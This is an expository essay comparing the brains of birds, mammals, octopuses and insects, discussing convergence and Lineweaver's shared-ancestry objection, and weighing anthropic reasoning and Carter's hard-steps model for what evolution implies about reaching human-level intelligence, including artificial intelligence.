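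Even a good match would have been ambiguous. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* reports the objection that two lineages can separately switch on the same old genetic program in different places, so two brain regions could use similar genes without descending from the same region in an ancestor.

### The three studies of February 2025

In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that combined the two approaches. The researchers measured which genes were active in individual cells, which let them follow a type of neuron from its origin in the embryo to its place in the adult circuit.

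Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied chicks, mice and geckos, which are all amniotes, the group made up of mammals, birds and reptiles. They recorded when and where each kind of neuron formed in the embryo and which genes it used. The mature sensory circuits looked much alike in the three animals, as Karten had said, but their neurons had formed in different regions, at different times and in a different order, and used different sets of genes to establish their identity. In *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (University of the Basque Country, 2025), Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work, says that these neurons do not derive from a common ancestor.

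In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues at Heidelberg University cataloged the cell types in the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. The two broad classes of neurons are excitatory, which make other neurons more active, and inhibitory, which make them less active. Chickens share most of their inhibitory types with mice and reptiles. They also share excitatory types in the hippocampus, but in most of the rest of the pallium, the excitatory types have diverged.

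Zaremba's team also found that neurons from different regions of a bird embryo can mature into the same type. This complicates Puelles's argument, because it means that a difference in embryonic origin is not enough to show that two neurons are of different types. But the case for separate evolution is stronger now because most excitatory neurons also differ in gene activity between birds and mammals.

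Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare regulatory DNA, the stretches of the genome that control when and where genes are active, in mice, chickens and humans. Quanta Magazine reports that the three species share some of the stretches that influence how the neocortex or the DVR develops. So birds and mammals evolved their circuits using some of the same regulatory DNA.

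### How different cells can form the same circuit

A neuron's role in a circuit depends mainly on where it receives signals from, whether it excites or inhibits other neurons, and where it sends signals, rather than on its ancestry. In an embryo, precursor cells divide, and the new neurons switch on particular genes, move into position and grow fibers towards their targets. Birds and mammals differ in the early steps but end up with neurons in equivalent positions, connected in a similar order. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types", and that she had not expected so much flexibility.

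In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compares this to the wings of birds and bats. Just as birds and bats each evolved wings from inherited forelimbs, birds and mammals each seem to have evolved complex circuits from an inherited pallium, inhibitory neurons and some regulatory DNA.

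The circuits are similar but not identical. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that input neurons in the bird DVR connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps select movements, and that neurons carrying signals within the bird pallium send more feedback to the input neurons than their mammalian counterparts do. Either difference could affect how birds make decisions, so by the corkscrew test they are better evidence for a second design than the contrast between layers and clusters. However, nobody has shown how much they matter.

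Researchers who accept the new data still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University and wrote a commentary on the papers for *Science*, says Puelles was. Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better. García-Moreno says both were right. Much of the disagreement is about the level of description, because the wiring is alike, as Karten said, but the structures develop from different sources, as Puelles said. Karten's further claim, that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had the complex circuits, now looks unlikely.

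### The part of the bird brain that has layers

In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues complicated the claim that birds have no layered cortex. They mapped the direction of nerve fibers in the bird pallium and found layers and columns, with a small circuit repeated across them much as in mammals. In *Conscious birds* (2025), Maldarelli and Güntürkün stress that this arrangement is limited to areas that process sensory information. It is missing from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which consists of clusters and does work in birds that the prefrontal cortex does in mammals, including much of the control of deliberate behavior.

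They suggest the difference depends on whether neurons have a spatial map to preserve. Visual signals reach the brain as a map in which neighboring points in the scene stay next to each other. A flat sheet of neurons preserves that map, and stacking several sheets lets different circuits analyze edges, brightness and color at each point. Neurons that combine information from many sources, or hold a goal in working memory, have no such map. If this hypothesis is right, layers are a good way to organize sensory input but have little to do with intelligence as such.

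Experiments on crows support the idea that the unlayered part is used for demanding tasks. In one, crows reported whether they had seen a signal so faint that they detected it only about half the time. Neurons in the NCL were active when a crow reported seeing the signal and silent when it reported seeing nothing, whether or not there had been a signal. Maldarelli and Güntürkün use this as evidence about consciousness, which is more controversial, but it at least shows that the activity of clustered neurons can reflect an animal's judgment and not just what reaches its eyes.

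At a larger scale, the two kinds of brain look more alike again. The prefrontal cortex and the NCL are both hubs with strong connections to many specialized regions. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, single out working memory in primates and crows as a remarkable case of convergence in both circuits and molecules.

*Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the connections between two visual areas in pigeons. The first handles simple features such as color and orientation, and the second helps to recognize objects. Signals pass both ways, but far more connections run from the first area to the second. Many neurons in the second area also contain SATB2, a protein that in mammals helps to form the neurons linking different parts of the cortex. This fits the idea that birds and mammals use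 some of the same genes in similar ways, but it doesn't settle which parts of their brains are homologous, and the tracing involved only a few pigeons.

*Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a study of turtles and geckos, describes the continuing disagreement over which parts of a bird's brain are homologous to which parts of a mammal's. The answer depends on how anatomists divide the pallium. Some divide it into four basic territories and others into six, and a third proposal replaces the boundaries in birds with a continuous gradient.

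### What two similar solutions say about the path

Crows and ravens reach the intelligence of a monkey or an ape without a six-layered neocortex, so that structure isn't the only path to that level of intelligence. A defender of the single-path claim could reply that the layers are still necessary for the last step to human intelligence, since no bird has taken it. The evidence from birds can't rule this out, but the only support for it is that the one species to take that step had a layered cortex. That species also had many other traits, so its having a layered cortex doesn't show that the layers were necessary.

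The case against a single circuit plan is much weaker, because birds and mammals arrived at similar circuits. Tosches takes this to mean that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. She says "it's a wild west" outside the vertebrates, and gives the octopus as an example. Balakhonov and Rose go further, suggesting that if crows and primates evolved a large working memory separately, there may be no alternative neural solution for higher cognition. Two successes of the same kind are some evidence for that, but they can't show that nothing else would have worked. A large working memory is also a function, which an engineer could provide without using a bird's or a mammal's circuit.

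The resemblance has two possible explanations, with different consequences for AI. It may be that the problem itself requires circuits of this kind. García-Moreno compares them to the pyramids of Egypt and South America, whose builders had no contact but needed a tall structure that would stay up. If he is right, engineers may well run into the same constraint. Alternatively, birds and mammals may have started with so many of the same parts that similar circuits were the easiest for both to evolve. In that case the constraint comes from vertebrate ancestry and need not apply to machines.

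Each explanation is probably true of some features. Bird and bat wings share arm bones because of ancestry and a broad lifting surface because of physics. Nobody yet knows which shared features of the pallium come from ancestry and which from physical constraints. Comparing more birds with more mammals won't settle this, because they all inherited the same parts.

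## Check distant lineages and shared ancestry

Octopuses inherited far fewer of those parts. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived about 600 million years ago, nearly twice as long ago as the ancestor of birds and mammals. Nautilus' *Another Path to Intelligence* reports the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's guess that it was a flat worm a few millimeters long, blind or nearly so, with a net of nerves that may have included a simple brain. Insects descend from the same ancestor. If octopuses or insects use circuits like ours, vertebrate ancestry can't explain the similarity, and if they manage without such circuits, there is more than one way to produce the abilities they share with us.

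### The octopus nervous system

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, far more than any other invertebrate group and within the range of vertebrates. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts three-fifths of them in the arms and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain. Most of the rest are in the optic lobes, which process vision. Other estimates for the arms are a little higher. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms to find and manipulate visually hidden items* gives 330 million neurons outside the central nervous system, and *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* gives 350 million for the clusters of nerve cells that run down the arms.

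Only about 30,000 nerve fibers connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, so the arms must process much of what they sense without the brain's help. The brain starts or stops an action, and circuits in the arm work out the details. Nautilus describes the arms as independent minds, which seems too strong because local control of movement is common in animals. The human spinal cord, for example, also handles a good deal of movement control.

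For learning, the most important part is the vertical lobe, which sits at the top of the brain and contains about 25 million cells, roughly half of the central brain. According to *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain*, octopuses that have lost this lobe are worse at forming memories. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, mapped a tiny piece of it, less than half a millimeter across. They cut the piece into 892 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and traced parts of 516 cells and the synapses (contacts where one neuron signals to another) between them. The circuit has three stages:

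1. About 1.8 million fibers bring in information, mainly about what the octopus sees.
2. These fibers spread their signals over about 22 million small cells. Each fiber reaches only about twelve of the small cells, and each small cell receives input from a single fiber.
3. The small cells converge on a much smaller number of large output neurons, which anatomists in the 1960s put at 65,000.

Learning takes place at the synapses between the fibers and the small cells, where heavy use causes long-lasting strengthening, called long-term potentiation. The lobe also contains about 400,000 larger cells that each combine dozens to hundreds of inputs. These cells probably inhibit the output neurons in proportion to overall activity, so that a specific pattern stands out from the background.

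Bidel and colleagues propose that the lobe's output restrains the octopus's tendency to attack anything that looks like food. An octopus that gets an electric shock when it attacks a certain target learns within about ten trials to leave that target alone. In their account, the small cells that signal the target's appearance respond more strongly after this learning, and the output neurons suppress the attack.

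Signals in the lobe pass from input to output with almost no internal loops. The few loops that Bidel and colleagues found were between fibers that seem to release slower-acting chemicals. This bears on the claim that high intelligence requires recurrence, because a brain region can evidently learn without much recurrence of its own. The octopus brain as a whole may still have plenty, though, and a map of one small piece can't show whether fibers from outside the lobe bring feedback into it.

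### What cephalopods can do

Most of the famous evidence for octopus intelligence is anecdotal. An octopus called Inky escaped from a New Zealand aquarium through a 106-foot drainpipe, and one called Otto squirted water at a lamp until the power failed. Gogola and colleagues warn that octopuses are hard to observe in the wild, that bare laboratory tanks may make their behavior less flexible, and that tasks designed for land vertebrates suit them poorly. In a somewhat better test at the Seattle Aquarium, two biologists wore the same clothes, and one fed the octopuses while the other poked them with a bristly stick. After two weeks, the octopuses approached the one who fed them and retreated from the other.

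Cuttlefish, which are close relatives, have done well in more controlled experiments. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, the animals learned to choose one of two panels depending on how they had encountered an item. The experimenters then presented something new and made the cuttlefish wait three hours before choosing. All five chose correctly. If each had guessed once, the chance of all five being right would have been 1 in 32, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. To succeed, a cuttlefish had to remember how it had perceived the item, which takes more than recognizing it.

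*Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* describes a test of memory for what happened, where and when. After a cuttlefish ate, a less preferred prey was available again in one place after one hour, and a preferred prey was available again in another place only after three hours. To eat well, the cuttlefish had to remember what it had last eaten, how long ago, and where each prey appeared. Old cuttlefish could still do this.

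Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported in 2021 that cuttlefish also passed up immediately available food to get a preferred shrimp, with the longest waits between 50 and 130 seconds. As with the African grey parrots, such results depend too much on the method to support a ranking of species. The cuttlefish experiments show that cephalopods have some flexible memory and self-control, but nobody seems to have given them a battery of tests like the ravens', so it is hard to say how they compare with monkeys or crows overall.

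### Insects

Insects learn with a pair of structures called mushroom bodies. In a honeybee, an odor activates a particular set of Kenyon cells, which are small neurons in the mushroom bodies. If a reward or punishment follows, the connections from those cells to the output neurons change, and the bee treats the odor differently next time. *Cephalopod Brains* notes that this model of bee learning is surprisingly similar to one that the anatomist J. Z. Young and his coworkers had proposed for the octopus.

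A bee's brain has only about a million neurons, yet bees can learn more than simple associations. In an experiment that Alice Bridges and colleagues published in 2024, bumblebees had to push one tab on a box out of the way before they could push another and reach sugar water. Bees left alone with the box never solved it, and the experimenters couldn't train demonstrators until they added a temporary reward at the first step. But about a third of the untrained bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without getting a reward for the first step. Bees can therefore learn from one another a behavior that none of them seem able to invent, though they still do much less than crows.

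### What these brains share with ours

All of these animals have neurons and learn partly by changing the strength of their synapses. In *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025) also point out a circuit pattern shared by the vertical lobe, the insect mushroom body and the mammalian cerebellum. Each spreads its inputs over a large middle layer, which then connects to fewer output cells. One likely advantage is that similar inputs activate different small groups of cells, so an animal can learn that one shape is dangerous without also changing its response to every similar shape.

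The hippocampus is similar too, in that one fiber makes large contacts on some types of cell and small contacts on others, and the large contacts can vary greatly in strength.

Octopuses and insects have no pallium, so they have neither a neocortex nor the clusters found in birds. The middle cells of such a network normally combine several inputs, but each of the small cells in the octopus circuit has just one. Bidel and colleagues suggest that a bundle of several hundred of these simple cells may function like a single complex neuron in another animal.

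The chemistry of learning differs as well. In the textbook case from the hippocampus, a connection strengthens when a receptor on the receiving neuron detects that the sending neuron is active while the receiving neuron is already excited. Octopuses don't use that receptor to strengthen connections. Their small cells seem to release a gas, nitric oxide, which travels back to the sending fiber and makes it signal more strongly. If several neighboring cells are active together, the gas may build up around them and strengthen all of their inputs. *Cephalopod Behavior* describes this as synaptic strengthening that parallels the mammalian form, within a radically different architecture.

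This could count either way under the corkscrew test. The molecules detect coincidence by different means, like a lever and a pair of gears, but both seem to strengthen connections that are active together. Someone who says that high intelligence requires a certain learning rule may be able to use nitric oxide to argue that the octopus isn't a counterexample, if the rule is stated broadly enough. That argument doesn't work for the claim that high intelligence requires a layered cortex.

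The shared motif also isn't enough to explain high intelligence, because animals without high intelligence have it too. A fruit fly has a mushroom body with about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain. Spreading inputs out and then bringing them together may be a good way for any animal to learn associations, while planning or reasoning may depend on something else. Nobody has traced the circuits behind those abilities in an octopus.

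### Lineweaver's objection

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver thinks biologists too often treat similar traits in distant lineages as having evolved independently. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he asks whether evolution tends towards human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build and operate a radio telescope. The astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan had argued that it does, citing fossil evidence that brains had grown larger relative to bodies in several lineages.

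Part of Lineweaver's answer is that people chose to track brain size because humans excel at it. Elephants that plotted nose length for their own ancestors would find an equally impressive trend. Most lineages that split from ours kept roughly the same relative brain size, just as most lineages that split from the elephants' kept short noses.

Lineweaver uses shared ancestry to explain cases such as dolphins, whose brains grew after their ancestors had separated from ours. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and already had a head, a small brain and genes that had long regulated brain growth. He compares these genes to a set of toggle switches. Thousands of species inherited them and met a variety of environments, so it isn't surprising that a few evolved large brains, even without a universal pull towards intelligence.

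Lineweaver applies the same reasoning to eyes. The animals that evolved them "independently" have been separate for about 500 million years, after sharing ancestors for about 3,500 million. They had the same photoreceptor proteins, and their common ancestor probably had a kind of proto-eye. He concludes that these lineages were independent for only 10 to 20 percent of their existence.

The objection is convincing for dolphins, but years of shared ancestry are a poor measure of its strength because most of those years passed before there were any neurons. The table applies Lineweaver's measure to three pairs of animals and lists the traits each pair's common ancestor probably had that could later help a large brain evolve.

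| Pair | Years apart | Share of 4 billion years | What the ancestor probably had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and dolphins | 85 million | 2% | A small mammalian brain |
| Humans and crows | 320 million | 8% | A simple brain with a pallium |
| Humans and octopuses | 600 million | 15% | Neurons and synapses, perhaps a very simple brain |

The octopus lineage split from ours only about twice as long ago as the crow lineage did, but the octopus brain is much more independent of ours than that suggests, because almost everything that distinguishes it from a nerve net evolved after the split. In *Children of time*, the Cambridge earth scientist Giovanni Mussini (2023) argues that the common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates plausibly had no brain, which would leave very few of the switches that Lineweaver's explanation relies on. Lineweaver thinks that heads evolved only once, 600 or 700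 million years ago. If the ancestor had a head containing a brain, the octopus inherited somewhat more than Mussini allows.

Lineweaver's objection limits two kinds of evidence about the single-path claim. If birds and mammals have similar circuits because they inherited the same switches, the similarity is no evidence that the circuits are necessary. Shared ancestry also limits what the unsuccessful lineages can show. All of them used neurons, so their failure to build telescopes isn't evidence about a system made of other parts. Comb jellies may be an exception to this shared ancestry, since the neuroscientist Leonid Moroz has argued that they evolved neurons separately, but they are not known for their intelligence, so they add little evidence.

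### Convergence, contingency and inherited parts

Simon Conway Morris, a paleontologist at Cambridge, collected hundreds of cases of convergence in *Life's Solution* (2003). Saber teeth, for example, evolved separately in cats and in a group of pouched predators. He concludes that only a few designs work well, that they evolve repeatedly, and that something like a human being was close to inevitable once complex life was established.

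His main opponent was Stephen Jay Gould, a paleontologist at Harvard. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould studied the animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about 500 million years old, and argued that nobody at the time could have predicted which of them would leave descendants. He thought that if we could replay the tape of life, different lineages would survive and probably nothing like humans would appear. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Lineweaver quotes, wrote that of more than 28 animal phyla, intelligence evolved in one and "doubtfully" in the cephalopods, and that even among vertebrates, high intelligence evolved only in one small group of primates.

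The octopus offers some support for both Conway Morris and Gould. Its eye has a lens, an iris and a retina, much like a human eye, and its vertical lobe spreads and recombines signals in a way also found in mammals and insects. Conway Morris would expect these similarities. Gould could answer that octopuses still didn't become anything like people, and that nobody would have predicted an intelligent relative of the snail with most of its neurons in its arms.

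Gould and Conway Morris disagree about how likely human-like intelligence was to evolve. Neither makes the single-path claim, which is about how many designs could support such intelligence. An outcome can be unlikely even if many routes lead to it. In his debate with Mayr, Sagan suggested that there may be many evolutionary pathways to intelligence, "each unlikely", whose chances add up. Conway Morris's view is closer to the single-path claim, since he thinks that few designs work. But he infers this from the results of evolution, which has always worked with living tissue and inherited genes.

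In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) and earlier papers, the philosopher Russell Powell tries to sort the cases that count against Gould from those that don't. He distinguishes true convergence from parallelism, in which lineages reach a similar result because they inherited the same developmental machinery. Only true convergence suggests that the task itself favors the result. A parallel change may just show that the same parts are easy to modify in the same way, so it might not happen again in lineages with different parts.

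Most lineages share some parts, so the distinction between independently evolved and inherited similarities depends on how specific those parts are to the trait. The gene Pax6 helps start eye growth in both squid and humans, but it doesn't contain instructions for building a lens, so sharing it doesn't explain why both animals have one. The forelimb bones that birds and bats share, however, explain much of why their wings have similar skeletons.

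Neurons and synapses are too general an inheritance to explain the octopus's vertical lobe, a learning center with millions of cells, since jellyfish have both and have no brain. But octopuses and insects may share a more specific inheritance. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the vertical lobe have patterns of gene activity similar to those of certain Kenyon cells, which are found in the mushroom bodies, the learning centers of flies. Other relatives of the mollusks, such as the ragworm *Platynereis*, have structures that look like mushroom bodies, and some biologists suggest that all of these go back to a common source. If so, the learning centers of octopuses and insects may be parallel developments of one old structure, and we should not count them as two fully independent cases.

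In 2010, Raju Tomer and colleagues went further, arguing from gene activity in *Platynereis* embryos that the animal's mushroom bodies share an origin with the vertebrate pallium. If the octopus's vertical lobe also shares an origin with the mushroom bodies, that would connect it to our own cortex. But as in the debate over birds, two lineages can separately reuse the same old genes. Even if Tomer's team is right, the ancestor presumably had only a small cluster of cells, perhaps for processing smells, which vertebrates and octopuses would still have expanded and organized in very different ways. The octopus's anatomy looks like true convergence on considerable intelligence, but it is still open whether its learning circuit does too.

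Powell thinks that basic minds evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods (the group that includes insects) and cephalopods. Animals with such minds perceive a world of objects and act on it flexibly. He doesn't extend this claim to human technological intelligence, which he thinks is probably an accident of our history.

### The one lineage that built technology

Only humans have open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned and tools improve over centuries. This is an exception to every argument from convergence. New Caledonian crows may have a little cumulative culture, because their leaf tools vary by region in ways that look like stepwise changes to an older design, but they haven't gone on to make anything more complicated. Crows and octopuses show that intelligence can evolve by several routes up to a point, but only primates have reached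 human level.

Lineweaver points out that octopuses have been evolving separately from our lineage for 600 million years, and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million, without either coming close to building a radio telescope. Mussini objects that the figure for octopuses is misleading because their lineage is much older than their intelligence. Early cephalopods had shells and probably had brains like that of the living *Nautilus*, a ring of nervous tissue with little internal structure. The folded lobes of some octopuses probably evolved much later, and more than once.

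By Mussini's count, social, tool-using intelligence evolved at least eight times in the last 100 million years or so: in cephalopods, parrots, corvids, elephants and their relatives, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. These eight groups have only three brain designs among them, because five are mammals, two are birds and one is the cephalopods. The mammalian and bird designs also both started with a pallium. Still, if most of these lineages became clever only recently, it is less significant that seven of them have not yet produced a civilization.

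A defender of the single-path claim can concede that several routes lead to lower levels of intelligence but insist that only the primate route leads to the highest. The usual reply is that the last step may have needed hands, language, culture or more neurons, rather than a new architecture. There is some evidence on each of these.

The speed of the change favors the reply. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated less than 10 million years ago, and Neanderthals, who split from us more than 430,000 years ago, made composite tools and ornaments. Mussini contrasts this short span with the hundreds of millions of years or more between earlier transitions, such as the origin of complex cells. The first stone tools may not have required a great leap either, since monkeys that pound stones produce flakes by accident that archaeologists can hardly tell from early cutting tools. A short time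 leaves less room for an entirely new kind of brain to evolve, but it doesn't rule out a small change in wiring with large effects.

Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, but size alone can't be enough. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, far more than a human has. Either the whale lacks something outside its brain, or the way its neurons connect matters.

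Hands are an obvious candidate for what the whale is missing. Lineweaver himself says that an animal that lives underwater and has no hands may lack the ability or the interest to build a telescope, however large its brain. But octopuses have eight capable arms and build little besides shelters. Many species live only a year or two, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young. Some dolphins pass on customs, including the use of sponges as tools, but can't make much with flippers. New Caledonian crows make tools and learn from one another, but have small brains. Each of these animals lacks at least one of the proposed ingredients, as we would expect if the reply were right. But with four ingredients and so few species, some explanation of this kind would probably fit anyway.

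The evidence for culture is stronger, at least for later human history. People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing, metal or farming. Human brains may have changed since then, but most of the difference between a stone blade and a radio telescope must come from accumulated knowledge. If the standard is building telescopes, as it is for Lineweaver, most of what makes humans exceptional may be culture. The comparison of small children with chimpanzees also supports a role for culture, since the children did better mainly on the social tasks, which matter most for learning from other people. And the bumblebee results suggest that an animal can learn something too difficult to invent alone without a large brain or a cortex.

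Culture can't fully explain the difference between humans and other apes. Apes raised among people have human teachers and tools. The bonobo Kanzi learned to use hundreds of symbols and understood a good deal of spoken English, but he never talked about the world as a four-year-old child does. Something in the human brain lets a child learn much more from human culture than an ape can. Researchers don't know whether this ability comes mostly from the number of neurons, a longer childhood, or new connections that support language.

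If a change in connections made humans so intelligent, it happened in a primate's cortex, and nobody knows whether a similar change could have happened in a crow's pallium. If the number of neurons made the difference, birds have never had a comparable chance to evolve such intelligence. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found almost 2 billion neurons in the pallium of a blue-and-yellow macaw, one of the highest counts they found in any bird. The human cortex has about 16 billion, and an animal that has to fly can't easily carry the extra weight.

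## Correct for the fact that observers exist only where intelligence evolved

The evidence from crows, octopuses and people all comes from Earth, which is not a random sample of planets. We study Earth because we live on it, and we could only have evolved on a planet that produced human-level intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes allow observers to exist.

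Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, describes how the statistician Abraham Wald advised on armor for aircraft in the Second World War. Wald recommended adding it where returning aircraft had no bullet holes, rather than where they had them, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Earth is like an aircraft that returned. If something usually stops intelligence from evolving, it didn't do so here.

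### One planet in ten or one in a trillion

Suppose that 10^22 planets have life. In the common world, human-level intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, so there are 10^21 civilizations. In the rare world, it evolves on one in a trillion, which still leaves 10^10 civilizations. A traveler who landed on a random living planet and found a civilization would have excellent evidence for the common world, since the find would be 10^11 times as probable there. But a civilization can only begin on a planet where intelligence evolved, so in both worlds every civilization that looks into its own past finds that it did.

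In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts human intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect not to find it. Finding it in bats and dolphins is therefore evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Our own intelligence provides no such evidence, because we would find it however hard it was to evolve.

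This only works if the universe is large enough. If each of N planets has a probability p of producing observers, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 10^22 planets, this probability is practically 1 in both the common and the rare world. With only a million planets, the rare world would have about one chance in a million of containing anyone, so our existence would be strong evidence against the rare world. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that a person's existence is evidence against values of p well below 1/N but shows little else about p.

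Not everyone accepts that our existence is such weak evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes an objection by Whitmire about the origin of life. Whitmire thinks we shouldn't treat life on Earth as certain just because we already know about it, and should instead ask how probable it was beforehand, when Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its kind. Applied to intelligence, this reasoning would favor the common world by the full factor of 10^11. But we singled out Earth only afterward, because intelligence evolved here, so it still isn't a random planet.

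### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers have two leading rules for weighing this kind of evidence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you want to know how the coin landed.

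Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from the observers in your reference class, the group of observers you might have been. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. In practice, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers whose situation would look just like yours.

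| Rule | Before you see your room number | After you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

Under SSA, you have no reason to prefer heads or tails before you see your number, because everyone is in your position however the coin landed. Seeing a low number then makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a low number after heads and only 1 percent do after tails. Under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see your number, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number then makes the two equally likely.

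Deciding between the common and rare worlds is like guessing the coin toss before you see your room number. If the reference class is everyone who belongs to a civilization, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, in either world, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and SSA gives no update. SIA multiplies the odds of the common world by 10^11, assuming civilizations are about the same size in both. Someone who first thought the rare world a billion times more likely would now think the common world 100 times more likely.

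The main objection to SSA is that nothing determines who belongs in the reference class. If we include all animals with any kind of experience, the share of observers who belong to civilizations is roughly 10^11 times larger in the common world, as long as such observers are a small minority. SSA then gives almost the same answer as SIA. So a choice that seems arbitrary can completely change SSA's answer. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question, but they support this with intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later.

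SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument. Sandberg's version starts from the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. If you are a random human, you are probably near the middle of the sequence of everyone who will ever live, so perhaps another 100 billion are still to come. With a constant population of 9 billion and lifespans of 100 years, that leaves about 1,100 years. Several philosophers developed SIA as a reply, because it assigns higher probability to larger populations, which cancels this pessimism.

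The main objection to SIA is that it makes people far too confident about the universe without looking at it. Shulman and Bostrom consider a version of the rare world in which only one planet in 10^1000 succeeds. Even if the scientific evidence made that version a trillion trillion times more probable than an easy one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the rare version was false. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. Brewer and colleagues find the same fault in a closely related rule. They imagine Alice, who has lived her whole life in a jail cell and is at first very unsure how often life arises on a suitable planet. Under this rule, reflecting that she exists makes her 99.9 percent sure that the chance is above one in a thousand.

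SIA still has some intuitive appeal. In one of Shulman's examples, a radio show flips a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should clearly suspect tails. But if it hadn't rung, you would still have existed and could have noticed the silence, whereas someone who never exists can't notice anything. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this difference matters.

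SIA favors worlds with as many observers as possible who see what we see, so it doesn't favor the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence arose quickly on nearly every planet, few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years, and aliens might have settled Earth before we could evolve. Within that limit, SIA's support for easy evolution outweighs almost any biological evidence, whereas under SSA with civilizations as the reference class, the details of Earth's history matter a good deal.

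### Carter's hard steps

One such detail is how late we evolved. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth with the Sun's lifetime, which he put at 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to a star's lifetime, so it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it were much longer, nearly every planet would run out of time before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would often do so late. Carter concluded that it was much longer, and therefore that human-level intelligence is rare.

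He explained the delay by a few hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines as steps that are "against the odds" in the time available. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T, and evolution has to take n hard steps in a fixed order. Once the earlier steps have happened, the chance that a hard step happens in any given million years is tiny and constant. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, their dates are therefore spread like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of T/(n + 1), so step m happens on average at mT/(n + 1), and the time left after the last step is on average as long as the gap between two consecutive steps.

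The formula doesn't include how hard the steps are. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, showed that the durations of such steps are similarly distributed, even if some are much harder than others. He imagines burglars who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. For them, a lock that normally takes a million years will have taken about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, just like a lock that normally takes ten hours. So timing can suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

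To compare this with Earth, we can use a window of 5.5 billion years, which allows about another billion years before the warming Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) lists the five steps that researchers have proposed most often. With n = 5, the average gap should be 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years. The table compares the expected times with the fossil and chemical evidence, using dates from Mills and colleagues and from *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025). All times are in billions of years after Earth formed.

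| Step | Expected | Evidence on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.9 | By 0.8 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1.8 | Between 1.6 and 2.1 |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 2.8 | By 2.9 |
| Animals | 3.7 | By 3.9 |
| Humans | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| End of the window | 5.5 | About 5.5 |

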